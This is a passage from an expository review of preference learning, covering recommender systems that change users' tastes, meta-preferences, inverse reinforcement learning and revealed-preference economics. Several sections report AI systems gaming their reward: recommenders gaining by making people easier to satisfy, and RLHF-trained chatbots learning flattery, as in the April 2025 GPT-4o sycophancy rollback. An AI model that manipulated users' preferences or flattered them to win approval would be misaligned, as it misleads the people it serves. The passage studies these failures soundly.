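Carroll and colleagues took up this harder question in 2024 with the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values each showing at −100. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values every further showing at +100. If the system is scored by Bob's preferences at the time of each showing, it loses 100 on the first and gains 100 on each one after that, so its total is positive from the third showing on. Bob would have been horrified by this outcome beforehand, but once he has changed he would be annoyed if the system stopped.

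They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Later approval excuses any change |
| The person at the start | She can't outgrow her first preferences |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping her do better than that |
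| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait pays |
| One version of her, picked as the right one | Somebody has to do the picking |
| Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging by initial preferences can fail in two ways, even though it sounds cautious. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that follows his initial preference turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him for the rest of his life, even though he is miserable.

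More data wouldn't remove these difficulties, because the comparison already assumes that the system knows every version of the person and how she moves between them. The numbers also don't determine which version is right. If a child hates piano practice at first and later loves it, the numbers could be the same −100 and +100 as in the conspiracy theory example, but many people would now say that the later self is right. They are relying on a judgement about conspiracy theories and pianos, or about how each change comes about, which the numbers don't include.

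### Preferences about preferences

One response is to ask the person which changes she would welcome. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, like the woman's wish that she enjoyed woodworking lessons more. Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, and they object to the penalty in the 2022 simulation because it ignores meta-preferences. They give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so that he wouldn't miss out on the cooking. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would benefit him. They suggest that a system that could foresee such effects should ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn people before they watch.

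This does better than the eight rules in some cases. Bob would refuse if asked beforehand. The child at the piano might well say that she hates practising but wants to be someone who plays. Franklin and colleagues add that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy for a friend to talk her into liking opera but object if an app does it in a way she can't notice.

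But a system can influence meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change these first and then change the person's other preferences with her approval. They say nobody knows how easy this would be, but they believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change both. This stability helps against a single evening of quarrels, but probably less against several years of them.

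If the app might have caused the woman's present meta-preferences, one could rely on those she had before she installed it. This applies the rule about initial preferences to meta-preferences, and it has the same fault. A man brought up to be ashamed of reading novels may have wished at eighteen that he didn't enjoy them. Few people would want his library app to act on that wish when he is forty. One could appeal to what he thinks of the wish, but his upbringing could have produced that opinion too.

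Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. A mild feeling that one ought to prefer documentaries is a poor reason to take away a comedy that one loves. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each preference, and can't do so from the meta-preference alone. Asking people what they prefer can also affect their answers. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, so a consent screen that offers "richer" or "more varied" content may produce some of the agreement it records.

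Meta-preferences are therefore good evidence that a particular change is unwelcome, especially when the person stated them before the change began and the system had nothing to gain from the answer. The woman's wish in March to watch more woodworking counts against what the app had done by May, but it doesn't prove that her preferences in March should override her later ones.

### The same loop in chatbots

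Companies commonly train chatbots in a similar way, using people's comparisons or ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues liken this to judging by the person's final preferences, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. Training rewards flattery or a confident tone if it makes people rate answers higher.

This happened at scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it praised and agreed with people far too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can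 favour more agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the offline evaluations looked good and users in small live tests seemed to like it.

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, and the people who gave it presumably meant it. Each may have been right that the answer was pleasant to read, but it was a mistake to treat thousands of such reactions as evidence that people wanted a chatbot that always behaved this way. The system learned to win approval, but the episode doesn't show that users' own preferences or opinions changed.

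*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive on political issues than standard campaign advertisements.

That result concerns deliberate persuasion, so it doesn't show whether a slant in everyday use would gradually change people's politics. It is even weaker evidence about a taste for clips of quarrels or joinery. People often already have a view on a political issue, but a new user may have no settled taste in clips, and making choices seems to change weak preferences most. A system trained on long-run engagement could also try many approaches and keep whichever worked on each person.

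## Can an observer separate what people value from the mistakes they make?

Suppose the app never changes the woman's tastes, and an observer has a complete record of what it showed her and what she did. The observer still can't tell from the record alone whether she watches quarrels because she values them or because she makes the same mistake every evening. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a rule that links what a person wants to what she does. If that rule is wrong about her mistakes, the observer will count some of them as things she wants.

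### From perfect to noisy rationality

Ng and Russell's original definition assumes that the person acts optimally. Such a person takes account of everything an action leads to. The value of action $a$ in situation $s$ is its immediate reward plus the value of the best she can do afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to situation $s'$, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A perfectly rational person always picks an action with the highest $Q$, so a single slip contradicts the model. Most later work therefore assumes noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are only more likely:

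$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

This is the logit rule with $\beta Q$ as the utility. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

Suppose a quarrel is worth 3 to the woman while it lasts, but tiredness the next day takes away 2, and a lesson is worth 1 now and another 1.5 when she uses the joint in a chair. The totals are 1 and 2.5. With β = 1, she should pick the quarrel 18 per cent of the time. If she picks it 80 per cent of the time in her log, an observer who trusts the rule has to infer rewards that put the quarrel 1.39 ahead, perhaps by concluding that tiredness hardly bothers her. The rule allows only for random mistakes and makes large ones rarer than small ones, so if she makes the same mistake on four choices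 out of five, the observer will take it for a preference.

A good fit doesn't show that the rule is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the common maximum-entropy version of this model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The resulting reward function is well defined, but it may not be the person's own.

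According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers who train chatbots with this rule usually keep β fixed, which treats systematic bias as if it were uniform noise. The paper proposes varying β so that people's less reliable comparisons of answers count for less. This requires a way to tell which comparisons are biased.

### What a perfect planner leaves open

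Some ambiguity would remain even if people made no mistakes. If the woman always picks the quarrel, an observer learns that nothing else on offer is better for her, but not whether the other options are worse or by how much. Her choices also fit a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then optimal. Doubling all the rewards wouldn't change which actions are optimal either.

Another ambiguity, called potential shaping, moves rewards around in time. Give each situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

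$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose Φ is 5 in her workshop and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, she now gains 5 on entering the workshop and loses 5 on leaving, so the changes cancel out over a whole visit. Her behaviour can't show whether she enjoys going in and hates coming out, or feels neither.

These ambiguities do little harm if the observer only wants to know which plans are better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that if someone is noisily rational and the observer has the right model of her, the inferred reward function correctly ranks all her possible policies, which are complete rules for what she does in each situation. The problem becomes serious when the observer doesn't know how she plans.

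### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is the process, with its biases and limits, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Formally, a planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy π. The observer sees π and looks for a pair that satisfies

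$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner returns π when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π for every reward function.

They then construct three extreme explanations that fit any policy. To apply them to the woman, suppose her policy is simply to finish quarrels and abandon lessons.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What would be best for her |
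|---|---|---|---|
| She does exactly what she values | 1 for finishing a quarrel or abandoning a lesson, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | What she already does |
| She does the exact opposite of what she values | −1 for finishing a quarrel or abandoning a lesson, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Abandoning quarrels and finishing lessons |
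| She values nothing and acts by reflex | 0 for everything | Returns the same actions for any reward function | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

A more sensible explanation than any of these might be that she wants to learn to make furniture but gets stuck on loud clips when she is tired. All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so searching for pairs that fit her log gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

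More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy and can predict everything she does. If she were a perfect planner, watching her in a wide enough range of settings would remove the harmful ambiguity. Without that assumption it may not, because each extreme explanation extends to any new setting. If she watches lessons on Sunday mornings, for example, the first explanation adds a reward for doing so.

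The potential loss is large. Regret is how much worse a policy does, by some reward function, than the best policy would have done. Suppose an app must choose what share $x$ of its clips should be quarrels, and that she either values quarrels at 1 and lessons at −1 or the reverse. The regret per clip is $2(1-x)$ in the first case and $2x$ in the second. An even mixture has a regret of 1 in both cases, half the worst possible, and any other mixture risks more. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, to show that whatever policy an assistant follows, it has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that the person's behaviour can't rule out.

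This is only a worst-case bound. If the app's engineers had good reason to think it 99 per cent likely that she values lessons, showing only lessons would have an expected regret of 0.02 per clip. But they couldn't get that reason from her behaviour alone.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

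Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that explain the policy become a program for it once you add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. The reflex explanation needs only the policy's program and a few extra lines, so it is one of the shortest. The other two extreme explanations are nearly as short.

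The sensible explanation has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much information this could take with an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to give its size for each kind of product, because it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They therefore conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the extreme ones.

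Even if that conjecture is wrong, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and have the planner pick the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour is the same. The program is also about as long, because picking the lowest takes no more code. Under this reversed explanation, the woman hates making furniture and benefits from whatever pulls her away from it.

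### How far the argument reaches

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the right explanation, and all the others could be very long. They restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This gap in the proof doesn't help an observer much, because anyone who picks a language to favour the right explanation must already have an opinion about which explanation is right.

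The conjecture about length is also open to doubt. The sensible explanation is complicated, but so is every way of producing human behaviour. If brains work by pursuing goals using fallible shortcuts, a description of the goals and shortcuts might be the shortest program for the behaviour. The reflex explanation would then be slightly longer. A common way to formalise a preference for simplicity halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so even ten extra bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter theory. This could be enough to reject the reflex explanation, but the sign-reversed one would remain.

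The theorem also covers only behaviour. Two brains could work quite differently and produce the same policy, so an observer who could look inside them would have evidence that the theorem doesn't cover. The observer would still need a rule for deciding which processes in the brain count as values. Asking the woman doesn't get around the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says that she wishes she watched fewer quarrels, the reflex explanation can cover that statement too. Her answer is evidence about her values only if the observer assumes that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind fairly well.

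People agree about many mistakes. If Sam ate a spoonful of wasabi because he thought it was avocado cream, nobody watching would conclude that he wanted his mouth to burn. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because the assumptions are partly about what counts as reasonable behaviour. An observer who adopts the assumptions nearly everyone shares can reject all three extreme explanations.

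Some cases remain disputed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They cite another in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The woman's quarrels may well be a disputed case, since Cowen would defend her impulsive self, while Kleinberg and colleagues side with the planner.

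Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that, given a few assumptions about planners and rewards, an observer can learn the rest from data.

### Doing better than imitation

Paul Christiano had described much the same problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open even with these advantages.

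The table is enough to imitate her. An app that had it could pick each clip exactly as she would, so it would play mostly quarrels. To do better than she does, it has to distinguish the choices it should copy from those it should correct. Predicting her choices more accurately doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model would also reproduce her mistakes. Christiano concludes that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought", because it determines what a system should do differently from the person it learned from.

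Christiano expects a description of people's errors to be about as hard to write as a complete description of their behaviour. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is really optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. He also thinks cognitive science might eventually show that the question is badly posed.

Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow domains where people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another, but not designing a city. By this test, a bookshop can probably use the method safely to infer which edition of a novel a customer wants, but an app can't safely use it to decide how she should spend her evenings.

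### Wrong models of options, information and plans

Besides misjudging a person's biases, an observer can be wrong about what she could do, what she knew or what she was planning, as Steinhardt and Evans discuss in *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017).

An observer who wrongly thinks that someone could have taken an action may infer that she strongly prefers not to take it. For example, he may conclude that she dislikes long films when her phone plan doesn't include enough data to watch them. He can also be wrong about what she knows. If she walks to a café that turns out to be closed, an observer who assumes she knew this will conclude that she wanted a walk. Similarly, if she keeps forgetting her passwords, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting might infer that she likes resetting them.

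Procrastination shows how a wrong model of planning can mislead an observer. Suppose Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. The effort is worth −1 to her, and she gets a reward worth 4 two days after she does the task. She discounts hyperbolically, so something $d$ days away feels worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Doing the task today feels worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33. Doing it tomorrow feels worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5. She therefore puts it off, and does the same the next day because the comparison hasn't changed. On the last day her only alternative is never to do it, so she does it.

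A rational person who cared about the reward would have done the task on the first day, so an observer who assumes rationality takes each day of waiting as evidence that Alice doesn't care. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference on a similar case. After six days, the model that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to the reward mattering less to her than the effort. When she finished on the last day, the model treated all her behavior as noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

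Long-term plans are hard to recognise because the evidence for them can be thin. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes her real goal but gets her schedule wrong on two days predicts only 98, so the wrong model scores higher on predictive accuracy. The way she works might reveal her purpose, but Steinhardt and Evans warn against relying on this. In language modelling, simple models that treated sentences as strings of words had long predicted text better than models that used grammatical structure. Platforms also record only part of most plans. A log may include a student's nightly reading of course notes but not the exam she was preparing for.

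### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed cases in which a person's behaviour differs very little from the assumed model, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

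An observer can infer the wrong preferences even if his model of a person is wrong only about the action he records. Suppose he records one precise movement of a joystick. The person follows the assumed model, except that she would be far more likely to make that movement if she had one extreme set of preferences. Those preferences are then the best explanation of the recording, but an observer whose model lacks the exception will infer something else. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice because an adversary would have to design the bias around the data.

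They also prove a reassuring result. Let θ be the true reward parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. If both are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, then

$$E\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $c$ measures how strong the concavity is. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under it, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

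Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the assumed model of their play became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had set the goal.

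Skalse and Abate are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems usually lack, and leave it unclear when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. If a quarrel is worth 0.01 more than a lesson and the observer infers that it is worth 0.01 less, the distance is tiny but the ranking is reversed. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

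This can happen when an observer misjudges how much someone discounts the future. Suppose a person is indifferent between a pleasure today and a finished chair in 100 days. If she discounts by 2 per cent a day, the chair must be worth 7.5 times as much to her as the pleasure. An observer who thinks she discounts by 1 per cent will infer that it is worth only 2.7 times as much.

### When biases help

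Biases can also make behaviour more informative if the observer models them correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging between two cars, each with one of four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so watching them gave almost no information about their rewards. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes tried to overtake by leaving the road, but only if they cared enough about speed. Watching these drivers gave about half the information needed to tell the four reward functions apart.

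In simple random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality that Chan and colleagues tested helped an observer infer what a person valued, at least at some strength of the bias. This benefit depended on the observer having the right model of the person's irrationality. An observer who treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored her behaviour and kept the initial guess. In many cases, knowing the type of bias could give better results than assuming noisy rationality, even if the observer had the strength of the bias wrong. The people were all simulated, so the study can't show how often real biases are informative.

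### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can list people's biases in advance, an algorithm might still be able to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner and then searched for the rewards that would make it produce her behaviour. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the observer knows her rewards in some tasks or her planning is close to optimal.

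They tested the method on simulated people moving around small grids. Some people acted optimally and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random noise. The table gives the average reward an assistant would earn by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the observer modelled the person | Reward earned |
|---|---|
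| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0 |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7 |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4 |
| Learned the planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6 |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong model, but only with an added assumption. Without one, the assistant earned almost nothing, as one would expect from the theorem. The neural network also planned imperfectly. When people were in fact optimal, the assistant earned about 87 per cent using the network and 98 per cent using an exact model of rational planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, a practical system would need to combine learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

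### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that this can make her preferences easier to infer. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so an observer can't tell from her choices which fruit she prefers. But a beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. In the paper's simulations, an observer who wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour was settled did little better than guessing.

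In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can recover in general from someone who is still learning. If the only assumption is that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can find her best option well enough by copying what she did last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values everything else. Someone who tries several genres of film and settles on thrillers may never show whether she prefers comedies to documentaries, which matters when no thrillers are available. The observer can estimate all her values if she is noisily rational and her own estimates become accurate over time, but this again assumes that her mistakes are random.

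Some biases don't fade with experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who misperceive their experiences but learn sensibly from what they perceive. Suppose a lesson would satisfy someone 80 per cent of the time, but she notices the satisfaction only half the time. She will behave exactly like someone who is satisfied 40 per cent of the time and always notices. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two people have the same starting beliefs and the same way of choosing, they produce identical patterns of action however long anyone watches. In simulations with up to 800 choices per person, the researchers' classifiers correctly identified which type of person they were observing 50.0 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

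An experimenter can reveal some biases by intervening. A person with confirmation bias discounts disappointments from an option she already believes in. If the experimenter makes that option fail repeatedly, a strongly biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given it up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types fairly reliably. The same test can't detect the person who overlooks half her satisfaction, because she perceives failures correctly.

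Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive in real use, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test also assumes that the person fits one of the two models. If the app showed the woman 16 dull quarrels in a row and she chose a seventeenth, she might have confirmation bias, or she might correctly remember that the quarrels are usually better.

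## Which extra evidence or assumptions repair the inference?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes she makes, so any repair needs extra assumptions or evidence. Economists have mostly added rules about which choices to trust, while recommender engineers have tended to add evidence such as survey answers and written requests.

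### Distrusting some choices

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that explain a person's choices from "normative preferences", which represent her true interests. They list five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complex options, little experience of the options, marketing, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times. At least three apply to the woman's evening, because autoplay makes the choice passive, the enticing captions are a form of marketing, and the tiredness comes the next day.

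One remedy is to require people to choose explicitly. An American firm required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan, and later enrolled only those who asked. Gabriel Carroll, James Choi and colleagues (2009) found in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* that early enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when employees had to answer. Presumably, many of the employees who did not enrol under the later rule had not decided against saving.

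An observer can use the list to judge when to doubt a choice, but not to learn what the person wanted instead. The remedy also assumes that a choice people have to make is better evidence than one they make by default. That seems right for pensions, though a person can also tick a box just to finish a form.

### One test with two defaults

Suppose the app tests two large random groups. Everyone sees a quarrel and a lesson side by side, and one starts after five seconds unless the person taps the other.

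| | Quarrel starts by itself | Lesson starts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the quarrel | 75% | 15% |
| Watch the lesson | 25% | 85% |

An observer with only the left-hand column would conclude that 75 per cent of people prefer the quarrel, and with only the right-hand column that 85 per cent prefer the lesson. If nobody avoids a clip merely because it started by itself, then under either default 15 per cent of people would watch the quarrel and 25 per cent would watch the lesson. The other 60 per cent watch whichever clip starts.

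*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) counts a comparison only if the person's choices never contradict it in any circumstance the analyst accepts. This test put cornflakes above muesli for the customer who visited only the first aisle. If the analyst accepts both defaults, the test ranks the lesson higher for 25 per cent of people and the quarrel higher for 15 per cent, and cannot rank them for the other 60 per cent. The true share who would be better off with the lesson could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 85 per cent.

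Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices made in circumstances where people evidently misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain may look left before crossing and step in front of traffic coming from the right, though they don't want to be hit. Similarly, if eye-tracking showed that people hardly ever notice the lesson when the quarrel is about to start, the analyst could discard the left-hand column, and the lesson would win by 85 to 15. But discarding the right-hand column would make the quarrel win by 75 to 25, so the result depends largely on which choices the analyst discards. Discarding choices is easy to justify for the pedestrians but harder for the woman at nine in the evening, who can see what she is choosing and is only tired.

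Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, also try to infer the preferences of the 60 per cent whose choice depends on the default. They start with "consistent choosers", whose choice doesn't depend on the default, and assume that these people choose what they prefer. In the test, 25 of every 40 consistent choosers (62.5 per cent) choose the lesson.

People who follow the default may have different tastes from those who choose consistently, so the analyst can adjust for known traits such as age. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 users are under 30. Only 100 of these younger users choose consistently, and 30 of those choose the lesson. Of the 500 older users, 300 choose consistently, and 220 of those choose the lesson. If people who follow the default have the same tastes as consistent choosers in their age group, 150 younger and about 367 older users prefer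 the lesson. That is about 52 per cent of all users, compared with 62.5 per cent before the adjustment.

This calculation works only if the default does not affect which clip is better for people and age captures whatever distinguishes the two kinds of chooser. Even then, a feed user who finds quarrels very hard to resist will tap through to the quarrel whichever clip starts, so she counts as a consistent chooser and her choice is used to infer other people's preferences too. The method removes errors caused by the default, but not errors that people make under both defaults.

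### Anchoring behaviour to a survey

An engineer can ask some of the people who completed a clip whether, for example, it was worth their time, rather than deciding in advance what completing it means. The app might ask this after a small random sample of clips. A model trained on the answers can then use people's behaviour to predict how they would have answered for the other clips. People might say yes to 35 per cent of the quarrels they finish late in the evening, and to 80 per cent of the lessons they abandon but save. The app would then give more weight to the abandoned lesson than to the finished quarrel.

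YouTube has surveyed viewers for years. Its surveys ask them to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars (Goodrow, 2021, *On YouTube's recommendation system*). The company counts the time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Few viewings are rated, so a model predicts ratings for the rest.

A platform that surveys viewers at random still can't control who answers. Suppose 40 per cent of viewers thought a clip was worth their time, and they answer 10 per cent of surveys while the others answer 5 per cent. Then 57 per cent of the answers will be yes. Marlin and colleagues found this problem in song ratings, and collecting more responses doesn't fix it. If the bias is the same for every clip, the ranking of clips may still be right. But the bias may differ between clips, because people absorbed in a series of quarrels are probably less willing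 than most to stop for a question.

The engineer also has to decide when to ask. Straight after the clip, while she is still laughing, the woman might say it was worth watching. The next morning, she might say the evening as a whole was not well spent. Both answers could be sincere, so the timing of the survey partly determines which of her judgements the system will serve.

### One rare signal that engineers trust

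Surveys interrupt people, so Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) looked for similar evidence in the log. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* treats a tweet's value to a user as a hidden quantity that influences actions such as liking, replying and clicking. None of these actions is a reliable signal alone, so the method needs an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the designers are willing to trust. On Twitter they used the "See less often" option, which people select rarely but seldom by accident.

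A simplified version shows how one rare signal can give meaning to common ones. Let $V = 0$ if a clip is unwanted, let $A = 1$ if the person presses "see less", and let $b$ be everything else she did with the clip. Assume that people never press the button on a clip they value, and that they press it on a fixed share $a$ of unwanted clips whatever else they did. Then

$$P(A = 1 \mid b) = a\, P(V = 0 \mid b) \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(V = 0 \mid b) = \frac{P(A = 1 \mid b)}{a}$$

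Suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of unwanted clips. If they press it on 0.8 per cent of the clips they finish, 40 per cent of finished clips are unwanted. If they press it on 0.1 per cent of the clips they both finish and save, 5 per cent of those are unwanted. An engineer who doesn't know $a$ can still conclude that a finished clip is eight times as likely to be unwanted as one that the person also saved. A model that has learned such patterns can apply them to people who have never pressed the button.

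The result depends mostly on the assumption about the fixed share. Suppose people who finish an unwanted clip are only half as likely to press the button as other people with unwanted clips, because the next clip has already caught their attention. The true figure for finished clips is then 80 per cent instead of 40, and the error can't be detected from the log. The anchor also determines what "value" means. "See less often" may capture irritation well, but a user who feels at midnight that she has wasted an evening on clips she enjoyed might never have pressed it. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge this and argue that designers should state what they mean by value before trying to measure it.

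### What platforms found when they tried other signals

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) came out of a workshop with university and industry researchers, who then gathered public evidence for what platforms had learned. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform. Adding other signals, such as measures of an item's quality and surveys about individual items, raised retention further. Approval from people who usually differ from one another, called "diverse engagement", also worked as a sign of quality.

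Retention is also an engagement measure, but it is somewhat better than session length if people reflect before deciding whether to open the app, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume. Students who feel trapped on TikTok also come back, however, so return visits don't show whether people are glad that a platform exists.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that changes in ranking can affect how often people say they have had particular experiences, such as harassment. Effects on broader measures, such as well-being, satisfaction or polarisation, were seldom large enough to detect in an ordinary experiment. Better signals may therefore improve a feed without visibly changing people's lives. The effects may also take longer to appear than the experiments last.

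### Thirteen choices or a few sentences

People can also tell a system what they want, and language models have made it much easier for systems to use their answers. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more from people's words or from their choices.

The participants were 267 adults in the United States. Each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then, with those choices in view, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully. Participants then made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's earlier choices, another received the person's instructions, and each had to predict the new choices.

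The agent given the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the agent given the instructions 71 per cent. The difference is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65 per cent, because some lotteries were better than others by almost any standard, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six.

Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from hard questions, or from questions designed to expose known inconsistencies in how people treat risk. Two choices from easy questions, where nearly everyone would pick the same lottery, brought the agent only to 68 per cent.

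Ellis and Huang think people's own instructions did worse because people struggle to put their preferences into words. They had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, and an agent given these was right 73 per cent of the time. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as people's own, and used words such as "expected" and "value" much more often, where people had written "highest" and "chance". This shows that a text can carry as much predictive information as the choices. But Claude was describing what people had done, and some participants may have been describing what they meant to do instead.

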